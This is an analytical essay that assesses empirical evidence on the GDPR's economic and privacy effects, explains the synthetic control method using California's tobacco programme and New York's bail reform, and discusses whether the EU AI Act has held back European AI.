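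They also found that page views and revenue per recorded visit rose, which suggests that the people who refused consent were already less keen visitors. According to *Balancing act*, a policy brief Goldberg wrote for SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, a model based on this pattern put the share who refused between 0.6% and 11.7%. At the top of that range, refusals explain nearly the whole fall, and real revenue drops by only 0.4%, or about $360 a week for an average firm in the sample. At the bottom, the formula above implies that more than 11% of real activity disappeared. The study is decent evidence that the GDPR cost websites some business, but it hardly narrows down how much.

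The evidence of a real loss comes mostly from display advertising. In the appendix, display traffic fell by 26%, while email traffic fell by about 10%, barely more than the 8.5% fall in direct traffic. This evidence also depends on the assumption that people who click on advertisements are no more likely to refuse consent than people who type in a site's address.

Researchers can get around the problem by following people who have agreed to be tracked. The *Report Card* describes such a panel, with members in Britain, Spain, the US and Brazil. After the GDPR, the European members visited 14.9% more websites than the others and submitted 4.8% more search terms per topic. Zhao, Yildirim and Chintagunta, who ran the study, thought that people may have felt safer online, which would be a benefit, or may have had more trouble finding what they wanted, which would be a harm. People who let researchers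 track their browsing presumably care less about privacy than most.

### Apps that disappeared

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) reported the most alarming result in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and cut the arrival of new ones by 47%. They estimated that the missing apps would reduce consumer surplus, the value people get from products beyond what they pay for them, by 32% in the long run.

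The study compares apps before and after the law, with no group of apps that escaped it, so anything else that happened to the Play Store in 2018 would look like an effect of the GDPR. *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (Kollnig and Binns, 2022) points out that Google was removing old and low-quality apps at the time, on a scale not seen before in the store's ten years. The timing fits this explanation better. Janßen and colleagues theorized that existing apps with few users should leave when the law takes effect "but not before". However, more than 600,000 apps vanished between late March and the end of April 2018, before the law took effect, including over 116,000 in one day. The count then held steady for a few weeks and fell by another 750,000 between 19 May and October.

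Apple's App Store had no similar collapse. It lost about a tenth of its apps in the year or two before the GDPR and about another tenth afterwards. Apple's apps had to obey the GDPR too, so they can't show what would have happened without it. But a law that made a third of Google's apps unviable should have done visible damage at Apple. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers, and one in seven reported removing an app because of the new requirements. That is a real effect, though it looks small beside the loss of a third of all apps. (The survey missed any developers who had given up altogether.)

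The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss. Both stores received roughly 200,000 new apps a quarter until the middle of 2017 and about half as many by late 2018, and Google's purge can't explain the fall at Apple. The 32% figure depends on this slower arrival of new apps, so much of the criticism from Kollnig and Binns doesn't apply to it. The missing apps included some that would have been widely installed, since the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total.

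But the decline began well before May 2018. Janßen and colleagues suggest that developers were anticipating the GDPR, since an app launched in 2017 would earn much of its money under the new law. Yet their measures of developers' interest in the GDPR, such as comments on programming forums, stayed low until the quarter it took effect. A maturing market, with fewer good ideas left for new apps, would also have affected both stores at once. The GDPR probably discouraged some developers, but the study doesn't show whether it caused most of the fall or a small part.

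### Less data, at a slightly higher cost

The evidence on firms' use of data is better, because it has a comparison group and a source that doesn't depend on anyone's consent. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, by Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (first released in 2024, revised in February 2026), uses records from Microsoft's cloud computing service to compare European firms with similar American ones. Relative to the American firms, European firms reduced their data storage by 26% and their processing by 15% after the GDPR. Johnson notes that the effects were modest at first and grew.

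They then modelled how firms combine data and computing to make their products. Firms behaved as if the law had made data 22% more expensive. But data is a small part of most firms' spending, so the estimated increase in total production costs was only 0.1% to 0.6%. Critics and defenders of the GDPR could therefore each truthfully quote a figure that suits their case.

The main weakness is that the records come from a single cloud provider. A firm that moved its customer files to its own servers, or to one of Microsoft's rivals, would seem to have deleted them. American firms with European customers also had to comply, which would make the estimate too low. The cost figures also rely on a model in which firms would have put the missing data to good use, whereas a firm that deletes old records it never used saves money.

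### Venture capital and the 26% figure

The most quoted number about investment, also 26% by coincidence, comes from work by Jia, Jin and Wagman. According to INFORMS, the society that published it, they combined two databases of investment deals and compared EU technology ventures with those in the US and the rest of the world. Johnson's review reports that the monthly number of EU deals fell by 26% relative to the comparison group once the law applied. The fall was largest for companies that were young, sold to consumers or handled a lot of data, which is where one would expect the GDPR to do the most harm.

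The study had less than a year of data from after May 2018, and its title describes the effects as "short-run". It also counted deals, and the number of deals can fall without much change in the amount invested if the smallest ones disappear first. If some investors moved their money to American companies, that would make Europe's loss look larger than it was.

*GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, makes the much bigger claim that investment has fallen by 26% relative to the US since the GDPR, widening a gap that came to $1.21 trillion between 2015 and 2024. If the 26% comes from Jia, Jin and Wagman, ITIF has presented a short-run fall in the number of deals as a lasting fall in the amount invested. The period for the $1.21 trillion gap also starts in 2015, before the EU had adopted the law.

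*Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (NBER, 2025), a later paper by some of the same economists, suggests a much smaller effect. It examines 97,717 deals from 2014 to 2019. EU deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to US deals, and the money in them fell by 13%. Deals by European investors showed no statistically significant decline. The paper estimates the loss of American investment at about $1.6 billion a year and finds that the effect weakened over time. Even if the effect had stayed at full strength for seven years, the loss would total about $11 billion, or less than 1% of ITIF's gap.

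The two sets of results are hard to reconcile. American investors took part in far fewer EU deals than European investors did, so a 21% fall in American-led deals can't by itself produce a 26% fall overall. The longer period may explain some of the difference. Many American investors also kept investing in the EU by joining deals led by European partners who knew the local rules.

The current version of the paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), has a better design, called a triple difference. It measures how the investment gap between industries that use a lot of data and those that use little changed in Europe, then subtracts the change in the same gap in the US. A slump in all European investment would cancel out because it would affect both kinds of industry. The paper finds a 19.2% relative decline in data-heavy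 European industries, but only in funding rounds that had American investors and no European ones. This is good evidence that the GDPR made Americans less willing to invest without European partners, but it doesn't show how much less money European companies received in total.

### Large vendors and smaller profits

Most websites use outside companies, or vendors, to place advertisements and measure traffic. Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver recorded which vendors about 27,000 websites used before and after the GDPR. The number of vendors per site dropped sharply, and sites tended to keep the biggest ones. According to SIEPR, Google's market share rose from 28.8% to 31.9%. Peukert and colleagues, cited in Johnson's review, also found that the market became more concentrated.

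This is a simple before-and-after comparison, but the change came so suddenly at the deadline that the GDPR is the obvious cause. By the end of 2018, both the cut in vendors and the increase in concentration had disappeared. The researchers reasonably don't attribute the rebound to the GDPR alone, because weak enforcement and the industry's own growth also played a part. Still, a change that lasted about half a year does little to support the claim that the law entrenched Google.

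Studies disagree about how much the GDPR reduced profits. Chen, Frey and Presidente compared industries in 61 countries according to how much they sold to the EU. The *Report Card* reports that their 2022 working paper found an 8% fall in profits and a 2% fall in sales. It adds that small technology companies lost nearly twice the average share of profit, while large ones avoided the loss. *GDPR* (2025), a paper by the French data protection authority, CNIL, cites a 2024 article by Frey and Presidente that found a 2.1% fall in technology firms' profits and no fall in sales. Koski and Valmari, whose work Johnson reviews, compared nearly 267,000 European and American firms. They found that profit margins fell by 1.9% in data-heavy industries but did not change significantly across all firms.

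The design used by Chen, Frey and Presidente would mistake any other trouble in trade with Europe in 2018 for an effect of the GDPR. Koski and Valmari had only one year of data from after the law, when firms were paying the one-off costs of getting ready. The direction is probably right, since few people doubt that hiring lawyers costs money. I would trust the figures near 2% more than the 8%, 

because two separate designs arrive at them.

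### Did people get more privacy?

The 26% cut in stored data was a loss for firms but also a privacy benefit for their customers. The GDPR required firms to keep less personal data, and a firm that stores less has less to leak.

Other measures of data collection are mixed. Aridor, Che and Salz studied travel websites, using sites outside the EU for comparison. The *Report Card* gives their main result as a 12.5% drop in the cookies available to track users, so some people evidently refused tracking. The remaining users became 8% more trackable, probably in part because people who used to delete their cookies, and so kept reappearing as new visitors, now opted out instead. *Before and after GDPR* (Kollnig, Binns and colleagues, 2021) examined nearly two million Android apps and found limited change in the presence of tracking by outside companies. Janßen and colleagues found that apps became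 less intrusive, but the trend had started before the law.

People didn't feel much safer either. The *Report Card* describes a German study, based on a panel survey and an experiment, that found no increase in trust in the organisations that collect data. Johnson cites annual surveys of Norwegian students from 2018 to 2020, which found no increase in their privacy awareness or their sense of control over their personal data.

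Data breaches would be a more direct measure, but here too the law affects the data, because it changes how many breaches firms report. Suppose firms suffer 100 breaches a year and report 30 of them. A new law improves security, so breaches fall to 80, but it also requires firms to report them, and they now report 48. The official count has risen by 60% even though breaches have fallen by 20%.

Researchers can avoid this by measuring a harm that somebody else records. Johnson cites a study of American state laws that required firms to disclose breaches. It measured identity theft instead of breaches, and found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1%. The states adopted their laws separately, which also gave the researchers a comparison group. Johnson's review includes no comparable study of the GDPR.

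### Putting a price on it

Even a perfect count of deleted files wouldn't measure how much people valued the deletion. To estimate the value of the GDPR before it applied, Sobolewski and Paliński asked Polish university students to choose between services that offered different data rights at different prices. From these choices, they estimated that the GDPR was worth €6.50 per person per month. If all of the EU's roughly 450 million people valued it as much as the students did, it would be worth about €35 billion a year.

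That total deserves little confidence, because students in one country aren't typical of Europe and people often say they would pay for things they don't buy. The students were also valuing rights described on paper, which firms later honoured unevenly. Another estimate, cited by CNIL, put the value of giving British consumers more control over their data at £1.1 billion a year, or about £16 per person. The Polish study's figure was €78 per person, though the two surveys asked about different things.

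A structural estimate uses a model of how people make choices to calculate how much better or worse off a change leaves them. The best-known one for the GDPR is Janßen and colleagues' estimate of a 32% loss to users from having fewer apps. It leaves out any privacy benefit that people don't consider when they choose an app. Janßen and colleagues acknowledge this and present the figure as a loss for policymakers to weigh against other aims.

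Some firms may have gained too. In a field experiment that Johnson reviews, a large European telecommunications company emailed some customers to ask for consent that met the GDPR's standard and delayed the email to others. The company could then market to more of the customers it had asked, and it earned more from them. This is one of the cleanest comparisons in the literature because the company decided who got the email first. But the experiment tested a well-designed consent request at only one company, and asking for consent is a small part of what the law covers.

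In a paper written for an academic event in May 2025, CNIL tried to draw more attention to such gains. It argues that complying with the GDPR can be an investment that improves security and customers' trust. It also complains that few researchers have tried to measure the benefits for firms, and very few the benefits for individuals. CNIL enforces the GDPR in France and so has an interest in finding benefits, but it concedes that economists are "still a long way" from an overall estimate of whether people are better off, and that nobody can yet measure the effect on GDP convincingly.

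CNIL's argument that the GDPR can't both be poorly enforced and impose high compliance costs in the same country is weak, because careful firms can spend heavily while careless ones do nothing. *Unlocking growth* (Decarolis and Firullo, 2025) found a similar pattern in interviews with industry experts. Large firms bore the full cost, many smaller ones didn't comply, and much of the money went on working out what the law meant. Amazon, which had earlier received one of the largest GDPR fines, funded this research, so the findings also call for some caution.

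### Why the costs are easier to count

The costs of the GDPR mostly fall on organisations that already keep accounts. Investment databases list deals, app stores list apps, and companies record their legal fees. In a 2018 survey of German firms that Johnson cites, 35% said data protection rules hampered their innovation and 4.7% said the opposite. There is no equivalent survey of people who would have had their identities stolen without the GDPR, because those people don't know that it protected them.

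The benefits are also spread thinly across the population. A careful study can detect a loss of $1.6 billion in American investment because it involves a few thousand deals at most. A benefit of the same total value would be worth less than €4 a year to each person in the EU, which is too little for any survey to detect. Much of the data comes from firms such as Adobe and Microsoft, which record page views and storage but have no reason to record whether people felt less watched.

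Researchers have measured more of the GDPR's costs than its benefits, which can bias a verdict even when every study is honest. A reviewer who adds up the findings can easily treat unmeasured effects as zero. Johnson suggests that the literature may have neglected what the law was meant to achieve. A reviewer can also overstate the benefits by counting the new legal rights without checking whether anyone uses them.

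When the evidence is lopsided, it is better to ask how large the unmeasured benefits would need to be to justify the costs. If the GDPR's main cost is a 0.1% to 0.6% rise in production costs, fairly modest gains in privacy might justify the regulation. If it destroys a third of the value people get from apps, the gains would have to be very large. Readers can then debate a definite quantity and see which cost study matters most.

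### Was the GDPR a mistake?

The studies support the criticisms that the GDPR raised costs, deterred some American investors and generally hurt small firms more than large ones. They also suggest that it did less for privacy than lawmakers hoped, at least in apps and online advertising. But the GDPR was a mistake only if these harms outweighed its benefits, and no study has measured both.

Judging the GDPR also requires an alternative to compare it with. Most of the research compares it with what the EU had before 2018, the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which firms could often ignore because regulators seldom enforced it. That research doesn't show how Europe would have fared with no privacy law, or with a GDPR that had lighter requirements for small firms. Many of the findings are arguments for that lighter version. Decarolis and Firullo criticize the law's costs, but they recommend clearer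 guidance and simpler certification for small businesses rather than repeal.

People also blame the GDPR for the effects of other laws. Decarolis and Firullo note that most of the trouble with cookie banners comes from the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, which governs what websites may store on a person's device. Repealing the GDPR wouldn't remove the directive's requirements.

*Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) reviews 125 empirical articles and warns against judging the law a simple success or failure. It also criticises researchers who study one part of the law, such as consent, and then judge all of it. This seems right, and it applies equally to judging the GDPR from a study of venture capital.

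Whether the EU chose reasonably in 2016 is a separate question. Economists had warned by 2012 that privacy rules might favour large firms and slow innovation, so the EU could have foreseen some of the harm. According to CNIL, the European Commission concentrated in its 2012 assessment on administrative burdens and the cost of differing national rules. On that evidence, the stronger criticism is that the EU paid too little attention to a known risk, which would be valid even if the benefits turned out to be large.

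### What carries over to AI rules

The percentages measured for the GDPR, such as the 26% fall in venture deals in 2018, are no basis for predicting the size of an AI law's effects. The GDPR restricts the use of personal data, which almost every firm uses, while an AI law might apply only to hiring software or to a handful of companies that train the largest models. Even the GDPR's own effect on AI is uncertain, since research on AI patents that CNIL cites found that the net effect on innovation could be statistically insignificant.

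Who bears the GDPR's costs is a better guide to the effects of AI rules. Legal advice and paperwork cost small firms more relative to their revenue, so AI rules that require the same paperwork from everyone will probably favour large companies too. Exempting small firms would reduce this advantage, but investors might still avoid companies that hope to grow too large to qualify.

The timing of an evaluation also affects its conclusions. The rise in concentration among web vendors disappeared within months, the retreat of American investors eased over about a year, and the reduction in data storage kept growing. Someone who judged the GDPR in the summer of 2018 would have overestimated its lasting effects on concentration and investment and underestimated its lasting effect on data storage. An early study of an AI law could be wrong in the same ways.

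The problem of vanishing data may be worse for AI. A law requiring companies to report accidents involving AI will increase the number of reported accidents, even if it makes AI safer. Governments could prepare by collecting figures that don't depend on companies' reports, such as insurance claims or hospital records, starting a few years before the law applies. Without those earlier figures, a rise in reported accidents could mean that the law was either failing or working.

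## California's tobacco programme and the synthetic control method

The GDPR took effect across Europe on one day, so researchers had no similar place to compare it with. When a single American state passes a law, researchers can compare it with dozens of other states, but if they choose among those states after seeing the results, they can make almost any law look good or bad. Synthetic control makes most of that choice with a formula, using only data from before the law. The method became widely known through a study of a Californian tobacco law.

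Californians approved Proposition 99 in November 1988, and it took effect in January 1989. It raised the state's cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and put the money into health and anti-smoking programmes, including advertising campaigns. It also encouraged towns to restrict smoking, and about 140 required smoke-free restaurants by 2000. Cigarette consumption per person more than halved in about a decade. But as Carlos Mendez explains in *The Synthetic Control Method in Stata*, sales were already falling nationally, so simply comparing California before and after 1989 would overstate the law's effect.

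### Why the American average fails

In 2010 Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, compared California with 38 other states. These are the cigarette packs sold per person before the law:

| Year | California | Average of 38 states | Synthetic California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 127.1 | 132.8 | 127.0 |
| 1980 | 120.2 | 136.6 | 120.4 |
| 1988 | 90.1 | 114.2 | 91.6 |

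Californians bought about 6 packs fewer than the average in 1975, 16 fewer in 1980 and 24 fewer in 1988. The gap was widening long before the law, so the parallel trends assumption behind difference-in-differences looks false. At the 1980s pace of about one pack a year, the gap would have grown by another 12 packs by 2000 without the law.

Using the full national average also biases the estimate in the other direction, because Massachusetts, Arizona and Oregon adopted similar programmes in the 1990s. Including them makes California's law look less effective than it was. Fichtenberg and Glantz used the rest of the country to predict California's cigarette sales, and estimated that by 1997 the law had cut them by about 14 packs per person a year. Abadie and colleagues estimated 24, and think the other states' programmes explain part of the difference.

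### Building a synthetic California

The researcher first chooses the donor pool, the places that could contribute to the comparison. Abadie and colleagues used 38 states, after leaving out four that had started large tobacco programmes, seven that had raised cigarette taxes by at least 50 cents, and Washington, D.C.

Each donor j then gets a weight wⱼ. No weight can be negative, and together they must add up to one. In the simplest version, a computer searches for the weights that minimise

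Σₜ (Y₁ₜ − Σⱼ wⱼYⱼₜ)²,

where Y₁ₜ is California's sales in year t, Yⱼₜ is donor j's sales, and the outer sum covers only the years before the law. Abadie and colleagues used a slightly more complicated version. They matched California on seven characteristics: sales in 1975, 1980 and 1988, cigarette prices, income, beer consumption and the share of people aged 15 to 24. The computer also chose how much each characteristic counted, so that the resulting mix would follow California's sales as closely as possible from 1970 to 1988.

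The best mix was 33.4% Utah, 23.4% Nevada, 19.9% Montana, 16.4% Colorado and 6.9% Connecticut. The other 33 states got a weight of zero. If one state had matched California better than any mix did, it would have received all the weight.

The weights then stay fixed. For every later year,

synthetic California = 0.334 × Utah + 0.234 × Nevada + 0.199 × Montana + 0.164 × Colorado + 0.069 × Connecticut,

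and the estimated effect is California's actual sales minus this figure. The two lines ran close together for 19 years and separated soon after the law passed. By 2000 actual sales were about 26 packs per person below synthetic sales. Over the whole period from 1989 to 2000 the gap averaged almost 20 packs, a fall of about 25%.

An invented example with three donors is small enough to check by hand. The law begins after year 3.

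| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State with the law | 100 | 95 | 85 | 65 |
| Donor A | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Donor B | 120 | 120 | 110 | 100 |
| Donor C | 130 | 140 | 130 | 135 |
| Average of A, B and C | 110 | 110 | 100 | 95 |
| Half A, half B | 100 | 95 | 85 | 75 |

An equal mix of A and B matches the state exactly in all three early years, although no single donor resembles the state and neither does the donors' plain average. Average sales in that mix are 75 packs in year 4, compared with 65 in the state, so the estimated effect is 65 − 75 = −10 packs. Difference-in-differences with the plain average would give −15 packs, because from year 3 to year 4 sales fell by 20 packs in the state and by 5 in the average donor.

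### Why a match in the past should hold in the future

States differ in ways that nobody measures, such as how much their residents worry about health. Difference-in-differences can cope with this if the trait has the same effect every year, because subtracting one year from another removes it. But worry about health might have mattered little for smoking in 1970 and a great deal by 1995. Abadie and colleagues allow for that. Leaving out the measured characteristics, their model of sales without the law is

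Yᵢₜ = δₜ + λₜμᵢ + εᵢₜ.

Here δₜ is whatever affects all states equally in year t, μᵢ is the hidden trait of state i, λₜ is how much that trait matters in year t, and εᵢₜ is noise. If a mix of donor states matches California's outcomes through many years in which λₜ went up and down, the mix probably has about the same μ as California and should respond to later changes in λₜ in the same way. Difference-in-differences is the special case in which λₜ never changes.

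The argument depends on having many years of earlier data, and Abadie and colleagues prove that the bias shrinks as the number of years grows. With only a few years, the mix may be matching noise. In the invented example, the three weights must add up to one, so only two can be chosen freely. Two free weights can often fit two years of data exactly, whatever the states are like, so only year 3 offers a real check.

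### Placebo tests and the smallest possible p-value

A gap of 26 packs is evidence that Proposition 99 had an effect only if such gaps are rare in states that passed no such law. To check this, Abadie and colleagues pretended that each of the 38 donor states in turn had adopted Proposition 99. They built a synthetic version of that state from all the others, with California now among the donors, and measured the gap between the two after 1988. Since these states had no such programme, their gaps show how large the method's errors can be.

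They couldn't simply rank the gaps, because some states are impossible to match. New Hampshire sold more cigarettes per person than any other donor in every year before the law, and no average of lower numbers can reach the highest one. Its synthetic version typically missed by about 59 packs before 1988, compared with less than 2 for California. The researchers therefore also ranked the states by a ratio,

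average squared gap after the law ÷ average squared gap before it.

California's ratio was about 130, the highest of all 39 states.

The p-value is the share of all the states, including the treated one, whose ratio is at least as large as the treated state's. If the law did nothing and each state was equally likely to come first, California would do so one time in 39, so p = 1/39 = 0.026. California always counts itself, which means the top of the fraction can never be less than one. With J donors,

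smallest possible p = 1/(J + 1).

With three donors, p cannot fall below 0.25, however large the effect. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 donors, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99, about twice the number of other American states. A study with only a handful of donors cannot find a significant effect at the usual 0.05 level, so a null result from one is not evidence that a law was harmless. This seriously limits projects such as the synthetic European Union built to study the AI Act, since few economies resemble the EU.

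The p-value of 0.026 means that California ranked first out of 39 states. Even a p-value this low needs some care, because California wasn't assigned its tobacco programme at random. Smoking may already have been about to fall in a state whose voters approve a tobacco tax, for reasons that the earlier data don't show.

### Where the method breaks down

A poor match before the law is the easiest failure to spot. If the synthetic version was already off by 15 packs, a later gap of 20 is weak evidence that the law had an effect, and Abadie and colleagues advise against using the method in such cases. Poor matches occur most often when the treated place is extreme. A researcher studying AI investment in California, for example, would face the same problem as with New Hampshire, because no mix of other states matches California's level of investment.

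Synthetic difference-in-differences is a partial remedy. It gives more weight to donors whose sales moved in parallel with the treated state's, even at a different level, and to the earlier years that best resemble the later ones. Carlos Mendez's *Synthetic Difference-in-Differences (SDID) in Stata* applies it to Proposition 99 and shows that it and the two older methods are all weighted versions of one regression. It would help with a state that always sells 30 packs more than the others while following the same ups and downs, but it can't help with one whose sales move unlike any other state's.

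California's programme may also have affected smoking in the donor states. Anti-smoking feeling may have spread from California to Utah, or tobacco companies may have moved advertising money from other states to California. Abadie and colleagues argue that either would have reduced smoking in the donor states, so the programme's true effect would be larger than their estimate.

Cross-border shopping would do the opposite, and the effect could be surprisingly large. California had about 30 million people in 1990 and Nevada about 1.2 million. If the average Californian had bought one pack a year in Nevada instead of at home, sales per Nevadan would have risen by 25 packs. Nevada makes up 23.4% of synthetic California, so sales per person there would have risen by about 6 packs. Adding the one-pack fall in California, the estimated fall would be 7 packs per person, although nobody smoked less.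 Abadie and colleagues cite research finding that long distances keep such purchases low in California. That is reassuring, but I would still want to see the result without Nevada.

Leaving out one donor at a time is a standard check on how much the estimate depends on each one. In the invented example, the best available mix without donor B is about 63% A and 37% C. This mix looks like a good match because it stays within two packs of the treated state in every year before the law. But its sales in year 4 are about 81 packs. The estimated effect therefore grows from −10 to −16, which shows that the estimate depends heavily on donor B.

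Whichever donor states researchers choose, the method cannot separate the law's effect from the effect of something else that happened only in California. In 1994 the state banned smoking in enclosed workplaces. If legislators would have passed the ban without Proposition 99, part of the estimated effect is due to the ban. The estimate also includes the effects of the tobacco industry's response, which was to spend more on promotion in California, and of the state's decision to divert some of the money to unrelated medical services. The 26-pack estimate therefore reflects the whole campaign as California ran it and the industry resisted it, and is a poor guide to what a 25-cent tax would do elsewhere.

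### Picking the specification that works

The formula sets the weights, but the researcher still chooses what to match. Some researchers match the outcome in every earlier year, some in a few selected years, and others only its average. Ferman, Pinto and Possebom (2018) tested how much this freedom matters in *Cherry Picking with Synthetic Controls*. They generated 10,000 sets of artificial data in which the treatment had no effect, and analysed each with seven common specifications.

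Each specification alone gave a false positive 5% of the time, as intended, but with 12 periods before the treatment, at least one of the seven specifications gave a false positive about 14% of the time. (If the seven had been independent, this would have been 1 − 0.95⁷, or 30%.) With 400 earlier periods, the chance was only slightly lower. In real American data on wages and employment, with fake treatments and 12 earlier years, it was between 13% and 26%.

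Most of the problem came from specifications that matched only the average or only three of the earlier values. Dropping these reduced it considerably, especially when there were many earlier periods. Ferman and colleagues therefore recommend matching on many earlier values, reporting several specifications, and combining them into one test. Without the combined test, readers would need a rule for what to conclude when the results disagree.

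The Proposition 99 study matched cigarette sales in only three earlier years, a kind of specification that Ferman and colleagues advise against. They re-ran the study in 14 ways. Among the versions that fitted well, the estimated effects were similar in size, but p-values ranged from 0.026 to 0.077. A test combining only the versions that fitted about as well as the original also gave 0.077, which means California ranked third out of 39 states. Ferman and colleagues don't accuse anyone of cherry-picking. The law probably cut cigarette sales substantially, though the evidence is a bit less exceptional than a first-place ranking would suggest.

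### New York's bail reform

On 1 January 2020 New York State abolished cash bail and pretrial detention for most people charged with misdemeanours or nonviolent felonies. Critics expected more crime. Zhou, Koo and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Control Analysis of the Short-Term Impact of New York State's Bail*, gathered police data from 27 large cities and built a synthetic New York City for each of five types of crime. They had many donor cities but could study only the first 75 days of the reform, before the city locked down for COVID-19.

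Assaults were 3.9% higher than in the synthetic city and thefts 8.7% higher, but placebo cities often had gaps as large. Drug crime showed no significant change either, and the burglary estimates were too noisy to show much. The reported increase in robbery was significant, with a p-value of 0.0.

That p-value is impossible under the rule above. Zhou and colleagues ranked New York against 20 placebo cities without counting New York itself. Counting it gives a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.048. They also corrected for testing five types of crime, and the same correction raises 0.048 to about 0.22, well above their threshold of 0.1. Their other test of robbery, based on the average gap, wasn't significant after correction either.

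Another reason to doubt the robbery result is that robbery sometimes also produced extreme results when the researchers repeated the analysis as if the reform had started at various points in 2019. An earlier version, *An Empirical Evaluation of the Impact of New York's Bail Reform* (Zhou, Koo and colleagues, 2021), had described the robbery result as null but less conclusive, which seems more accurate.

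The opposite conclusion, that the reform "did not increase" crime, is also too strong. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the reform left about 3,000 defendants free who would otherwise have faced bail or detention, and that under fairly pessimistic assumptions they might have committed 900 offences during the study. New York recorded roughly 56,000 offences of the five types in those 75 days, so 900 offences would be an increase of only 1.6%. The study couldn't distinguish an 8.7% rise in theft from chance, so it had almost no power to detect an increase that small.

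The donor list also wrongly includes Buffalo, which is in New York State and had the same reform. A donor under the same law should never be in the pool, but the damage is small because Buffalo's weight was 3% or less.

Wu and McDowall studied the whole state over a longer period and compared it with states that had been through the pandemic but kept their bail laws. They needed this comparison because murders in New York rose by nearly 47% in 2020, and people could easily have blamed the reform. According to Hartley (2023), in *SCJ Study Finds State's Bail Reform Law Did Not Increase Crime*, New York's murder rate exceeded the synthetic state's by only 0.02 per 100,000 people a month, which was not statistically significant. In a state of 20 million, that is still about 50 murders a year. The study gives no good reason to blame the reform for them, but it can't rule that out.

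### Fixing the design in advance

The weights depend only on data from before a law, so a researcher can choose them without knowing what happened afterwards. Abadie and colleagues consider this one of the method's main attractions. Pre-registration, or publishing the plan of analysis in advance, would let other people verify that the researcher did so. But researchers usually study laws whose results are already available, as Ferman and colleagues point out, so nobody can tell whether they looked at the results before publishing the plan.

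Researchers can at least disclose later changes to their analysis. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) examines an AI writing tool that the petition site Change.org gave to users in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before users in Australia. The researchers registered their difference-in-differences analysis and stated where they went beyond it, such as by measuring how similar the petitions became. They also ran a synthetic control check that added New Zealand and India to Australia as donors. With only three donors, that check can suggest that Australia wasn't an unusual comparison, but a placebo test can't reach statistical significance.

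Colorado's narrower AI law offers a better opportunity because it doesn't apply until January 2027. A researcher could still publish the outcome to be measured, the donor states and the weights before any results exist. The matching period would have to end before the original act passed in 2024, because employers may have been reacting to it ever since. The plan would also need a rule for dropping any donor state that passes its own AI law.

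## The EU AI Act and the claim that it held Europe back

Researchers have already built a synthetic European Union to test the EU's AI Act, a much bigger law than Colorado's. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as social scoring, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, health care and policing, and imposes light rules or none on the rest. Companies that make general-purpose models, the systems behind chatbots, have separate duties. Fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide revenue.

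Many people blame laws like the AI Act for Europe's weakness in AI. According to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025), US Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in early 2025 that the EU was "late to the race" because of its far-reaching digital regulations. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* reports that in 2024 American companies produced 40 large foundation models (general-purpose systems that developers use to build other products), Chinese companies 15 and EU companies three. It adds that the Act "appears designed to widen" this gap.

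Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, makes a more careful version of the argument. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, he named the Act among the laws creating regulatory uncertainty, according to *Draghi calls for a pause on EU AI Act* (Board Agenda, 2025). A year later, he said that the Act's first rules had "landed without major complications", but he wanted to pause the high-risk rules "until we better understand the drawbacks" (*Mario Draghi in Brussels*, 2025). He was warning about rules still to come, which doesn't imply that the Act had already done much damage. The research he cited was about the GDPR and the cost of data. The chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including Siemens and the French AI developer Mistral, had already asked for a two-year pause that July (Euronews, 2025).

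ITIF, the think tank that blamed the GDPR for a fall in European investment, opposes the Act for nearly the opposite reason. Nagrath, writing for ITIF, argues that American firms will bear a disproportionate share of the costs because they supply most of the AI that Europeans use. If so, the Act should narrow Europe's disadvantage, unless compliance is a greater burden for Europe's smaller companies.

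In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, Bradford (2024) accepts that Europe is behind but attributes this to a still-fragmented single market, underdeveloped capital markets, punitive bankruptcy laws and the lack of a policy to attract foreign talent, rather than to its digital rules. These causes are plausible, and most of them are older than any AI law, but they don't rule out the possibility that regulation also contributed.

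### When did the Act begin?

Any before-and-after study needs a start date, and the AI Act offers at least seven.

| Date | What happened or is due to happen |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposed the Act |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act entered into force, but none of the duties below applied yet |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the most harmful uses began |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models began |
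| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gained power to enforce those duties, and transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes began |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk systems built into products |

The earlier dates come from Fudan University's *The EU AI Act's First Revision* (2026), and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the start of enforcement. The last two dates are new because the EU postponed the high-risk duties, which had been due in August 2026 and August 2027. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, presents the change as a step towards competitiveness. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the postponement entered into force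 on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the first old deadline.

The counts of 40, 15 and three models all date from 2024, when companies did not yet have to comply with any part of the Act. The German Marshall Fund commentary *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* similarly argues that the Act is unlikely to explain much of Europe's lag when many of its provisions haven't started. This is a good reply to anyone who blames the cost of compliance, but a weaker reply to Draghi, because a law can deter investors years before it applies, as critics of Colorado's original act say happened there.

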